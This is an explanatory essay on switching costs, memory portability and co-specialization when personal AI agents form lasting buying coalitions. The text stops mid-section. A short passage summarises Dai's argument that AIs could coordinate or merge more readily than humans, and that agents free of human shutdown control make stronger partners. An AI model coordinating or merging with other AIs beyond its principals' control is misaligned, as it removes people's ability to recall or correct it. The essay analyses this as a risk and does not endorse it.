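# Switching Costs and Co-specialization in Coalitions of AI Agents

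## Personal AI agents, their coalitions and the right to leave

A personal AI agent is software that acts for one person or household. It searches, writes messages, buys things and negotiates, often without instructions for each step. Agents that serve different people could form lasting groups that bargain and buy together, and a person unhappy with such a group might lose more by leaving than they would gain. Economists call this lock-in and have studied it mostly among human customers and firms.

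In an invented example, a household's agent joins a group of about 3,000 other households' agents, which buys home insurance and electricity in bulk and negotiates with insurers, utilities and repair firms. Over two years the agent learns the group's procedures for filing claims, adds the household's consumption and repair history to a shared store, and promises on the household's behalf to cut electricity use at peak hours until the following spring. A second group then offers terms that would save the household about $400 more a year. The first group's rules let any member leave free of charge at a month's notice, but whether the household can sensibly do so depends on what it would have to rebuild.

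The household is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an AI agent acts. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses the word in the same way, describing AI agents as autonomous systems that pursue goals for human principals and treating them as participants in markets. A coalition is a lasting group of AI agents that have different principals and act together under shared arrangements. A company's fleet of agents does not count, because all of them serve one principal. Agents that join together for a single purchase and disband the same afternoon do not count either, because they have not had time to adapt to one another.

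Formal exit is permission to leave under the coalition's rules, and anyone can check it by reading them. Practical exit is the ability to leave without more loss or disruption than the principal could reasonably accept. It depends on facts that may not appear in the rules, such as how long an agent takes to adapt to a new coalition and whether its records can be used there. What is reasonable is a matter of judgement. Though a month of clumsier service is probably tolerable, a principal could not reasonably be expected to go a winter without insurance. The household has had formal exit since the day it joined, but its practical exit may have shrunk even though the rules have not changed.

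### Why agents would form coalitions

Buying power is the most obvious reason for personal agents to form coalitions, and the idea is older than today's language models. *Customer Coalitions in Electronic Markets* (Tsvetovat, Sycara and colleagues, 2001) discussed groups of buyers in commerce run through software agents. Such groups are now likely to become easier to organise. According to Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, near-term AI could make negotiations among many parties far more tractable, partly because it can process a lot of material quickly, and partly because a secure enough system could act as a go-between for information that people now keep to themselves.

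*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, by Seb Krier, gives the fullest picture of where this might lead. Krier leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private deal if bargaining were easy. It usually is not, because the parties have to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. Krier proposes that every person have an agent that learns their preferences and bargains on their behalf over matters too small for a human to bother with. For instance, a delivery truck's agent would either pay a fee to drive down a street where a child has asthma or choose another route.

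Some of these bargains need a group. Homeowners who face a developer could put their agents into what Krier calls a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and the software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, every owner receives the same price. Krier holds that members do best by being honest, because padding a number risks losing the deal and does not raise the payout. That seems right for most members, but if the common price has to satisfy every owner, the highest entry sets it, and whoever entered it can gain by padding. Krier also imagines the agents of 10,000 residents forming a coalition almost instantly to name their price for a factory's extra emissions.

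Such coalitions can dissolve once the deal closes. Members of the household's coalition have reasons to stay together, because insurance and electricity contracts come up for renewal every year and an insurer may well offer better terms to a group whose claims record it knows.

### Trading, merging and the ground between

In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list on advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared two AIs that want to cooperate to two corporations that can either trade or merge. Corporations that trade bear the costs of bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing opportunities because each side hides information. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation do not fully pursue its owners' interests.

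Dai suggested that merging might be a much better option for AIs. Two AIs would build a third to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, *w*·*U*₁ + (1 − *w*)·*U*₂, with *w* set by agreement. A utility function is a numerical score for how good each outcome is. The two originals would then hand over all their information and assets to the new AI. Each would need to check only once, during construction, that the new AI has the agreed goal, and Dai thought this much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. There would be no perpetual agency costs afterwards. If the analysis holds, a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into one.

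A complete merger would end the household's formal right to leave as well as its practical ability to do so, because the household would have nothing left to withdraw. Its wishes would be one small weight among thousands, and its records and assets would belong to the new system.

In 2019 Dai argued more broadly that AIs will probably coordinate with each other more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. Dai reasoned that designers can search a far larger range of possible minds than evolution did, that some of those minds will coordinate much better than humans, and that competition will favour them. Dai added that an AI that a human can shut down or change at will seems unable to merge with an AI that does not accept such control. By the same logic, the right to leave makes an agent a weaker partner in a binding deal if its principal can recall it at any time.

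An example from the debate over the 2019 argument shows why it matters whether agreements are binding. Suppose country A would defeat country B with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each side $1 trillion. If agreements were enforceable, the two could roll a ten-sided die instead of fighting and save the money. If they are not, A will attack after losing the roll, which raises B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99. An agreement that the other side can abandon may therefore be worse than none. The stakes are lower for a household, but an electricity supplier will likewise give a bulk discount only if it expects the buyers to be there next month. Some switching cost may therefore be part of what makes a coalition worth joining.

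Sceptics of the merging argument object that AIs' ability to coordinate will grow gradually and differ from one AI to another, and that present systems cannot merge at all. They expect power to concentrate slowly enough that people would notice the harm early and could pull back. Defenders answer that sufficiently advanced AIs could still end up acting as one agent. They add that engineers already merge models, by combining their weights (the numbers learned in training) or by training a new model on pooled data. The sceptics reply that combining weights differs from combining two agents' goals into one agent that pursues both. This distinction is sound for present systems, but it gives little evidence about later ones.

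The part of the objection about pulling back is weaker. People can notice a harm and still lack a workable remedy, as critics of the objection pointed out, citing climate change. Slow change protects the household only if leaving stays practical at each stage, which is the open question. The rest of the objection makes lasting coalitions more relevant, because it predicts that the coming years will fall between arm's-length trade and full merger, with agents that coordinate better than their principals could but still serve separate people who may want them back.

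### The disadvantage of acting alone

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (Kulveit, 2025) gives a different reason to band together. Gradual disempowerment is the worry that people will gradually lose influence as AI systems take over the work that made institutions depend on people. One proposed remedy is to give everybody a personal AI representative. Kulveit agrees that this helps at the margin but points out that corporations and states will have representatives too, and probably better ones. Corporations now rely on human brains, so a person who takes one on is up against other humans and can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit expects that a cheap personal agent would usually lose to a corporate agent running on far more computing power. In simulated haggling over electronics, vehicles and property, agents built on more capable models did earn more than weaker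 ones.

Even if individuals' agents were as good as a corporation's, they might still bargain less effectively. A corporation can design its agents to share information and strategy seamlessly, whereas individuals' agents each follow a different person's goals and may struggle to act together. Kulveit calls this a best guess and says there is still no good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining. Kulveit's research group tried to study such negotiations experimentally but had to cut nearly all of the work for lack of money.

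Kulveit's answer is something like a state aligned with empowering its citizens, not a league of personal agents. Still, the argument gives individuals a motive to pool. In the coalition, the household's agent shares analysis and bargaining weight with 3,000 others instead of facing an insurer's whole apparatus alone. The same argument implies that leaving is harder, because if acting alone means poor terms, the household's outside option (the best it could get if it left) is good only as long as some other coalition will take it in.

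### Personal agents in late 2026

Personal AI agents are now mass-market products. Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026, and CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half. Muse can open a browser and fill out forms for users and, in Meta's words, "negotiate on their behalf" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). It runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which also holds the user's data.

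OpenAI's equivalent, Dots, also appeared in September. On 2 December the company extended it from a $100-a-month plan to the $20 one (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). A Dot can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts its user connects. It can also hold a standing assignment. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI gives the example of catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, and promises that Dots learn what matters to their users. American subscribers can approve a Dot's purchases through a wallet in ChatGPT, and Dots will soon have their own email addresses, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. In a joint statement of 30 October 2026, presented on the UK Competition and Markets Authority's page *Agentic AI and consumers*,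 four British regulators set out how existing law applies to personal agents.

These products do much of what the household's agent does, but they don't belong to a coalition. No lasting coalition of personal agents has been well studied yet, and the closest research uses short tests. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes in which agents built on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, all now old models, sorted themselves into teams. They measured success by Nash stability, meaning that no agent would rather be in another team or on its own. When the prompt led agents step by step through comparing these options, 73.2% of outcomes were stable, compared with 41.8% with ordinary prompting.

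In the model, a team's value is the best skill any member brings in each area, averaged over the areas, minus a coordination cost that grows faster than the headcount. In one example, two agents are worth 0.21 together, or about 0.10 each, and adding a third with a useful extra skill lowers the total to 0.07, or 0.02 each. A coalition of 3,000 would have negative value by this formula, so the model suits small task teams and not buying groups. Its larger limitation here is that it leaves out time. A team's value depends only on its members' skills, nothing builds up between them, and there is no switching cost. An agent in the model therefore stays because it has no better team to join, which can't safely be assumed of the household.

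The use of contracts that language-model agents negotiate and carry out themselves is also largely unexplored, according to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026). In the paper's tests on a new bargaining benchmark, agents did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal. Positions are normally unequal when a household deals with an established coalition.

### What could hold a member in place

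Krier expects competition to keep agents loyal. In a market with "switching costs approaching zero", users would quickly spot and abandon agents that exploit them, and Krier judges network effects to be far weaker than in social media. The claim concerns the companies that provide agents, but a coalition's members would need the same protection. It is also in tension with another part of the essay, where the advocate becomes valuable by building an ever richer model of its principal over many conversations. If the principal cannot take that model to another agent, they lose more by switching as the model grows richer.

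A switching cost is the one-off cost of replacing what a party built for its current relationship and cannot take with it when it leaves. For the household, this would include the weeks its agent needs to learn how the second coalition files claims.

A network effect means that each member gains when others join. If the second coalition is still small, its promised discount may depend on many households moving at once, which no single household can arrange.

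Path dependence is the lasting influence of early, sometimes accidental, choices on later outcomes. The household may have joined the first coalition only because a neighbour mentioned it, and two years of adaptation have followed from that chance event.

The agent's skills, memory and commitments adapt over those two years. Its skills come to suit this coalition's procedures and perhaps its particular members, up to the point where the partners work better with each other than with any substitute. Its memory includes records of consumption, repairs and past negotiations, some of them in a store that the coalition runs. Its commitments are promises such as the one about peak-hour electricity, which binds the household until spring. The agent can relearn a skill and copy a file, but the household needs the consent of whoever is relying on that promise to get out of it early.

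## What a principal pays to leave: memory, relearning and commitments

The household's switching cost depends on how much it would have to rebuild after leaving its group. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes this as repeating for a new seller an investment already made for the current one, as when a customer closes one bank account and opens another or learns a second software package. Frequent-flyer schemes have a similar effect by contract, since a passenger who changes airline starts again at zero miles.

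### When leaving pays

Let *g* be the monthly advantage of the alternative once everything has settled down, and *S* the one-off cost of getting there. Let *r* be the monthly discount rate, which expresses how much less a dollar next month counts than a dollar today. An advantage of *g* a month that lasts for good is worth *g*/(1 + *r*) + *g*/(1 + *r*)² + …, which adds up to *g*/*r*. The principal should leave only if

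*G* = *g*/*r* > *S*.

Suppose the second group improves its offer from about $33 a month to $100, and *r* is 1%, so *G* is $10,000. If replacing the agent's memory would cost the household $5,000, relearning $3,000 and getting out of its commitments $4,000, then *S* is $12,000. The household stays even though the second group is better, which is called lock-in. If the memory could move for free and work equally well in the new group, *S* would fall to $7,000 and the household would leave. For the household to leave, the second group has to be better by *rS* a month, which is $120 in the first case and $70 in the second.

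The result depends heavily on the assumption that the advantage is permanent. If it lasts five years, *G* is only about $4,500, and the household stays even if moving its memory costs nothing. With *S* at $7,000, the advantage has to last about ten years for leaving to pay off. A 1% chance each month that the better offer disappears permanently reduces *G* to roughly $5,000. Few insurance or electricity offers stay ahead of a rival for ten years, so a real household would probably move only if *S* were much lower than $7,000.

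*S* should not include benefits that the first group provides. Suppose the first group's agents get repairs done for $120 a month less than the second group's could. The household would lose this saving every month after switching, so it belongs in *g*, which falls from $100 to −$20. The household then stays because the first group is better, not because it is locked in. To distinguish the two cases, one can ask which group a newcomer with the same needs and no history in either would choose. If newcomers choose the second group while the household stays in the first, the household is staying because of something in its past.

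### Where an agent's memory sits

The easiest part of an agent's memory to copy is stored text, such as bills, repair invoices, claims and conversation transcripts. Another part is the preferences the system has inferred from these records, for instance that the household will accept a higher deductible for a lower premium but won't wait more than two days for a plumber. The system may save such a preference as a short note or a score in a profile, or it may infer it again each time, in which case there is no entry to export.

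Users often can't see these entries. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* warns that people lose track of what their agent knows and where that knowledge is, and that they can't review or edit information that no interface shows them. A household also can't ask for a copy of entries it doesn't know about.

The rest may be in the model's weights. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* (Dorri and Zwick, 2025) distinguishes this parametric memory from external records such as logs and user profiles. If a provider trained a model further on the household's history, what the model learned would be spread across the same weights as the results of its other training, so the household could take it along only by taking the model.

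An experiment with robots shows that an agent's habits can be lost even when all its notes are transferred. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), several models controlled robots in 26 tasks, with or without the working memory that GPT-6 Astra had written for itself. With Astra's notes, Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on scenes it had almost never solved. But Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so its notes never mentioned doing so, and habits of this kind did not transfer. Similarly, a household's agent that routinely checks every contractor's licence may never record doing so.

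### What survives a move to another model

Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, ran the most careful test so far of moving memory between models. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each and used random codes as answers, so that a model could not know them from training. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each turned the histories into memory. Each model then answered the questions from its own memory and from the other's. In one format, the model summarised the history in free-form notes. In another, it filled in records whose fields were the same for both models.

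| Format | Model answering | Accuracy with its own memory | Accuracy with the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Free-form notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% |
| Fixed records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| Fixed records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The fixed records transferred with almost no loss, but Goyal and Ray designed the fields around these particular histories, and a household's affairs are less orderly. With free-form notes, the result depends on which model takes over from which. Qwen lost 13.3 points when it relied on Llama's notes, while Llama gained 9.9 points from Qwen's. The average over both directions shows no penalty, so the planned test for one failed, but a household moves in only one direction and could still face one.

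Goyal and Ray attribute about 80% of the notes' shortfall to the writing stage, before the move, when the model left facts out or garbled them. In a partial test, rewriting the notes in the new model's style recovered nothing. If a household switched from a Llama agent to a Qwen agent, accuracy would fall only from 37.6% to 33.9%, but it would still be 13 points below what a Qwen agent could reach if it had kept the notes from the start. The larger gap belongs in *S*, because *g* describes the new group once its agent knows the household.

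Repair depends on whether anyone kept the original history. With the notes alone, neither model recovered 90% of the performance that its own memory would have given. With the full history, Qwen reached that level in 34 of 48 cases, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama never did, because it hit its output limit every time. A move can also fail without warning. Goyal and Ray saw no error when they converted only half of a search index to a newer version of the software that matches questions to records, but they got only 5.0 of the 11.9 points that full conversion gained.

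These results come from small models and scripted histories, so the percentages won't carry over to the personal agents of late 2026, but the costs are still informative. If the household has its original records, rebuilding the memory costs a few dollars at most, far less than the $5,000 in the example. Replacing what nobody recorded or what the first group keeps is the expensive part.

Coding agents in *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) also did better with another model's memories than with none, and best with their own. In *Rosetta Memory*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that different models extracted different content from the same material, and that rewording a memory changed the answers of the models that read it. They also trained a pair of adapters that reduce the mismatch between models.

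An imperfect copy of the memory can be enough to restore practical exit. Under the exit condition, the household in the illustration leaves if the memory part of *S* falls below $3,000, so the move has to preserve just over 40% of the memory's value. Qwen kept 72% of its usual accuracy when it used Llama's notes. If value fell in proportion to accuracy, which is a crude assumption, the household would lose $1,400 of the memory's $5,000 value and would still leave.

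### How much the memory is worth

Brcic (2025), in *The Memory Wars*, calls AI memory "the most potent lock-in mechanism so far created", arguing that an assistant's usefulness grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory. Brcic acknowledges that this relationship still has to be measured.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers that drew on memory of the user with answers that did not. They preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%. When the prompt pushed for more personalisation, the share preferring memory fell to 34.6%. Memory helped GPT and Claude but hurt Gemini, a difference the overall figure hides.

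*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) found that current memory systems help a personal agent only slightly in learning how its user likes to be treated. In one case, a user objected to an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems stored the objection, but only one retrieved it for the agent when it next had to decide whether to contact the user.

So remembered tastes may be worth less at present than the talk of lock-in suggests. But two years of consumption data and repair invoices can persuade an insurer or a contractor however well the agent personalises its answers, and most of the $5,000 would have to come from such records. Dorri and Zwick argue, without offering measurements, that people who rely on an assistant to remember what they decided and promised stop remembering it themselves. They may then be unable to teach a new assistant, which raises the cost of switching.

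### Who keeps the memory true

A copied memory also goes stale. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, model a person's preferences as drifting. In each period a preference equals a fraction *ρ* of its previous level plus a random change, and a record of it keeps a fraction *ρ*²ᵏ of its value after *k* periods. With *ρ* at 0.85, a record keeps 72% of its value after one period and 27% after four. In their simulation, knowledge that is not about the person lost about 3% of its value in one period, while purely personal knowledge lost 28%. After a year away, the household's agent could therefore still know roughly how insurers handle claims, but it would be less sure of what the household wants.

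Staleness is the starting point of their economic model. Copying a memory costs nothing, but keeping it accurate takes work from two sides: the person has to correct it, and the platform has to maintain the system that stores and organises it. The stock of useful memory follows

*Q*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*Q*ₜ + *Y*,

where *δ* is the share that goes out of date each period and *Y* is what the two parties add. Each party works harder the more it gains from better memory. The platform earns money by licensing the memory to others. The person benefits from using it but is also exposed to harm whenever somebody else uses it, for example to work out the highest price they would pay.

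Let *n* be the memory's reach, the share of potential buyers who get access. In the simplest version, where the person receives no payment, new memory is

*Y* = *k*ₛ(*u*ₛ − *λn*) + *k*ₚ(*u*ₚ + *n*(1 − *n*)).

Here *k*ₛ and *k*ₚ measure how productive the person's and the platform's efforts are, *u*ₛ and *u*ₚ are their private benefits, and *λ* is the harm per use. The term *n*(1 − *n*) is licensing revenue, which rises and then falls because reaching more buyers means charging less. The formula holds as long as both brackets are positive. Wider reach then lowers both *Y* and the long-run stock, *Y*/*δ*, whenever *k*ₛ*λ* > *k*ₚ(1 − 2*n*). The paper's main result is therefore that widening access to memory can reduce the stock of good memory. Chen and colleagues count portability among the measures that widen access.

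If both productivities are 1 and *λ* is 0.3, the stock grows until the memory reaches 35% of buyers, then declines, and at 70% it is back to its level with no outside buyers. Paying the person for each use reduces the platform's share, so it improves total upkeep only if the person's effort is more productive than the platform's. Giving either side full ownership doesn't solve the problem, because in the model the other side then stops contributing.

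The result assumes that portability means wider reach, which is doubtful for the household. If the household takes its memory to the second group and the first group deletes its copy, still only one group holds the memory. Exposure grows only if the first group keeps the data. The model also holds the person's own benefit, *u*ₛ, fixed. A household that can use its memory anywhere has more reason to keep it accurate, which should raise *u*ₛ. In the numerical example, widening reach from 35% to 50% lowers *Y* by 0.0225. If *u*ₛ starts at 0.3, a 7.5% rise offsets that loss.

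Portability may also lead a coalition to spend less on maintaining its members' memory, since it has less time to profit from the work if it expects them to take that memory elsewhere. The model has only one platform, so it doesn't cover this, and Chen and colleagues leave the effect of competition between platforms open. They also exclude memory that describes more than one person, such as a household's, and say this is the exclusion they are least comfortable with. A store that pools the records of 3,000 households is even further from what they analyse.

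Their tests used a simulated economy with no real users. Across 36 settings, the model correctly predicted whether wider reach would raise or lower the stock about 86% of the time, but in the worst group of cases it was right only 51% of the time, about the same as chance. They say their argument would fail if users were found to contribute almost nothing to keeping their own memory valid. For now, the model is a good reason to limit how many parties hold copies, but only a weak reason to stop a household from taking its memory when it leaves.

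### Relearning

Even with a perfect copy of its memory, the agent has to learn how the second group works, including which form starts a claim, how much notice the repair pool needs, and when the group accepts bids. Brcic suggests measuring switching costs by lost productivity and by the time it takes to perform equally well on the new system. Both measures are needed because the cost depends on how far productivity drops and for how long. Suppose the household's service is worth $750 less in the first month, and each month's loss is a quarter smaller than the last. The losses add up to $3,000, the figure in the example. If the loss halved every month, the total would be $1,500.

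Written procedures should make relearning quick, since an agent can read a manual in seconds. The group's unwritten practices and the skills that fit particular partners take longer to learn.

Memory and relearning also overlap. An agent working from incomplete notes will make more mistakes in its first months, and some will look like unfamiliarity with the new group. Adding the two switching costs can therefore count the same loss twice.

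### Commitments

The invented $4,000 for commitments might consist of the following:

- $1,500 for a water-damage claim that the first group's agents are halfway through negotiating and that the household would have to start again alone;
- $1,000 for a guarantee, under which the household promised to cover part of another member's bill if that member failed to pay, and which it would have to buy its way out of;
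- $500 owed to the electricity supplier if the household breaks its promise to use less power at peak hours;
- $1,000 for reputation, because repair firms that work with the first group start jobs for the household without a deposit, and a new group's firms would not do so at first.

Unlike the other switching costs, many commitments expire. Waiting until the peak-hour promise lapses in spring saves the household $500, but the household forgoes the $100 a month it would gain by switching, so waiting saves money if spring is less than five months away. However, if the electricity promise ends in April, the insurance contract ends in September and a new guarantee begins in between, the household may never have a month free of all of them. A coalition could create such staggered end dates unintentionally, by signing contracts as they come up.

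Some exit charges are reasonable, because a household that breaks its peak-hour promise causes the supplier a loss. If the penalty equals that loss, the household will leave only when it gains more than the supplier loses. If the penalty is higher, the household will sometimes stay even when its gain from leaving would exceed the supplier's loss.

Reputation is harder to classify. A record of paying on time is accurate information about the household that a new group would want. If only the first group recognizes the record, the household has to earn its standing again, as a frequent flyer does with a new airline.

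### What people give up by staying put

Nobody has yet measured these costs for members of a coalition of agents. The best measurements concern people choosing for themselves, and some of the clearest come from health insurance. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) used a major change in the insurance that one large firm offered its employees. In a design close to the newcomer test, Handel compared two groups of new employees, about 1,500 in each and almost identical demographically. One group joined in the year before premiums changed, the other in the year of the change. Employees who joined once comprehensive cover had become more expensive were much less likely to choose it. Many of those who had joined a year earlier already had it as their default and kept it.

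Handel then estimated a model that also allows for health risk and risk aversion. Employees gave up $2,032 a year on average through inertia, according to Handel's summary in LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014).

That is about $169 a month, and a year of it has a present value of roughly $1,900 at the 1% monthly rate. Choosing a different plan from an employer's list surely takes far less than $1,900 worth of time and trouble. The 2011 working paper was titled *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, but the published article replaced "switching costs" with "inertia". "Inertia" is the safer word because the comparison shows that past choices keep people in their plans, but not how.

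In *Inattention and Switching Costs as Sources of Inertia in Medicare Part D*, Heiss, McFadden and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effects of inattention and switching costs on people's tendency to keep their insurance plan. Medicare Part D is the American programme of prescription-drug insurance, mainly for older people, and only about 10% of its members change plan in a year. In the model, people weigh the cost of switching only if they first notice that they should reconsider their plan. Using claims from 2007 to 2010, the researchers found that people were more likely to pay attention after a premium increase or a year of conspicuous overspending. Inattention was an important cause of staying, and switching costs also mattered. According to a summary by the USC Schaeffer Center, removing all switching costs from the model increased switching and reduced overspending only moderately.

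A field experiment on web search, where users can switch supplier in a few clicks, separates the causes more directly. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) required some people to choose between Google and Bing, which barely raised Bing's share. They paid some Google users to try Bing, and many of them came to rate it more highly and preferred to keep using it. They also switched some Google users to Bing by default, and many never switched back, which fits inattention better than preference. Satisfaction also plays a part. The team writes in ProMarket that Google is better, but by less than its users believe.

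A household that stays in its group may therefore face a high *S*, or it may be content, misinformed about the alternative or not looking. A personal agent that checks rival offers every month removes much of the inattention, provided it looks outside its own group, so figures from human customers probably overstate how often people with agents will stay. Mistaken beliefs may last longer, because an agent with two years of experience in one group has none in the other. The search experiment suggests correcting them by letting the household try the second group for a month while the first keeps the household's place, records and unfinished claim open.

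Easier exit would also have a drawback in an insurance group. Handel found that helping employees choose better substantially worsened adverse selection, in which people who are cheap to insure leave the generous plan and premiums rise for those who remain. *Inertia, Market Power, and Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* puts the cost of inertia in California's insurance exchange at 44% of the average premium. It estimates that removing inertia there would worsen adverse selection but also weaken insurers' market power so much that average premiums would fall by 13.2%. The effects are much smaller in markets where insurers already have little power, or where no scheme compensates them for taking on costlier customers. A buying group that loses its healthiest or most careful households first would need a similar compensation scheme.

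## Co-specialization: agents that work best with their own partners

In a second group, the household's agent would have to relearn some things that no manual covers. After two years, it knows whose agent gets the best prices from plumbers, and it understands that agent's one-line messages because the two have exchanged hundreds of them. It no longer follows wholesale electricity prices, since another member's agent does so for everyone. These habits are valuable only with the same partners, who have also adapted to it.

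### Generic, specialized and co-specialized assets

The term "co-specialization" comes from the economics of innovation. To profit from an invention, its owner usually needs complementary assets such as factories, distribution and repair services. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece sorts these assets into three types. A generic asset doesn't need to be tailored to the invention. With a specialized asset, either the asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on the asset. With a co-specialized asset, each depends on the other. When Mazda introduced the rotary engine, for example, the engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed rotary engines to repair.

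Mutual dependence can be unequal. Teece notes that container shipping relied on trucks more than trucking relied on containers, because truckers could switch from containers to flatbeds at low cost.

In the household's group, the ability to compare electricity tariffs is generic. Knowledge of the group's claims procedure is specialized, because it is useless elsewhere, while the group would hardly miss one of the 3,000 members who have it. Now suppose the household's agent negotiates with plumbers for 40 neighbouring households, using price records that another agent keeps in a format only the two of them understand. Their skills are co-specialized, because each agent would do worse without the other. If one could find a replacement more easily than the other, it could press for better terms.

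### How agents adapt to one another

Agents can divide up work without anyone planning it. Li (2026), in *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, started with eight identical learners and let them compete for 500 rounds. Each round took place under one of several conditions, such as a rising or falling commodity market. Every learner chose one of five forecasting methods, but only the learner with the best result updated its beliefs. A learner that happened to win early in falling markets therefore had more evidence about which method to use in the next one.

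Li measured the outcome with an index that is 0 when a learner's wins give it no preference among the conditions and 1 when it concentrates on a single one. The index averaged 0.75 across six sets of real data, from cryptocurrency prices to air quality. With four conditions, a learner at 0.75 puts roughly 93% of its weight on one of them if it splits the rest evenly. The main runs gave learners a bonus for winning in their preferred condition. Without the bonus, the index fell to 0.33, or about 70% of the weight on one condition, compared with 0.13 for learners that chose methods at random.

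The bonus therefore accounts for more than half of the specialization, though some appears without it. Competition is also harsher than in most coalitions, because only one learner gains in each round. Members of a buying group, for example, usually share their gains, and Li expects softer competition to produce less specialization. The specialists forecast 26.5% better than a population that all used the single best method, but Li did not compare them with one agent that switches to the right method for each condition, as a capable general-purpose model might. The learners also never handed work to each other, so they specialized without becoming co-specialized.

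Language-model agents in a team can divide labour through text alone. *Automated Stateful Specialization for Adaptive Agent Systems* (Vu, Ayyanar and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPEC, a system that creates specialists automatically. Each specialist is an ordinary model with unchanged weights, a prompt describing its role and methods, and a memory of its past work. Anyone who has the prompt and the memory can therefore set up the same specialist elsewhere.

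Partners also develop conventions, and without them problems appear quickly. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents a maze to solve, with about half the squares hidden from each agent. In one attempt, two copies of Grok 3 went wrong because one wrote positions as row and column while the other read them as column and row. OpenAI's o3 did better with a copy of itself, partly because its opening message fixed the notation and the starting point. Agents that work together regularly need to settle such conventions only once, and can then shorten their messages. A newcomer can read a convention that they wrote down, but not one that they learned through joint training, because it exists only in their weights.

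Training agents together can fit them very closely to each other. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TeamTR*, studied teams whose members take turns writing messages in a shared conversation and then receive further training one after another. An agent trained on old conversations learns to answer messages that its partners, having since been trained themselves, no longer send. If each round of training can change an agent by at most *δ*, the possible mismatch for the *i*-th agent grows with (*i* − 1)√*δ*. Added up over *n* agents, it is proportional to

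*n*(*n* − 1)/2 · √*δ*.

The factor in front of √*δ* is 3 for a team of three and 28 for a team of eight. Recording new conversations after each agent's training makes the penalty grow only in proportion to *n*. Teams of eight small models trained this way solved 87.9% of the problems on a mathematics test, compared with 58.7% for teams trained on old conversations. Skills stored in an agent's weights can thus become less suited to its partners even when no partner is replaced, because the partners themselves change.

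Once agents have specialties, the group has to know whom to ask. Eslami (2026), in *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems*, proposes calling on an agent only if its expected contribution exceeds the cost of involving it:

E[*V*(*C* with *i*) − *V*(*C*)] > *cᵢ*.

Here *V*(*C*) is the value that the agents already chosen would produce, and *cᵢ* is the cost of adding agent *i*. In a synthetic simulation with eight candidates, this rule selected about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible result. Selecting all eight achieved only 38.8%, because the extra agents cost more than the value they added. Performance fell to as low as 66% when the estimates of agents' value were noisy or when agents' skills reinforced each other in ways the rule does not account for.

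Those estimates are normally kept in the group's shared records, so the household would find them hard to rebuild. Its agent can copy its own notes on negotiating with plumbers, but the second group still has to learn that the agent negotiates well. Until then, the group may give the work to someone else, leaving the agent few chances to show its ability.

An agent may also lose abilities that its partners supply. Evidence on this is limited, and the outcome depends on whether anyone changes the agent's weights. A model with fixed weights cannot forget how to compare tariffs through lack of practice, but its notes on the task can stay sparse if another agent always does it. Vu and colleagues saw a similar effect when they allowed ten specialists instead of five. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 60.9%, which they attribute to each specialist getting too little work to build up a useful memory.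 Further training is riskier. In *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) warn that methods which change an agent's weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning new tasks erases skill at old ones. Sparse notes fill up again with practice, but a household whose agent had forgotten a skill would need to train it again or go back to an older copy of the model.

### Usual partners against competent strangers

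A simple measure of co-specialization is the difference

*D* = *V*(usual partners) − *V*(competent strangers),

where *V* is now the result the same agent achieves on the same tasks. The strangers have to be competent, meaning that they do well with partners of their own. Otherwise a large *D* might only show that they are bad at the job.

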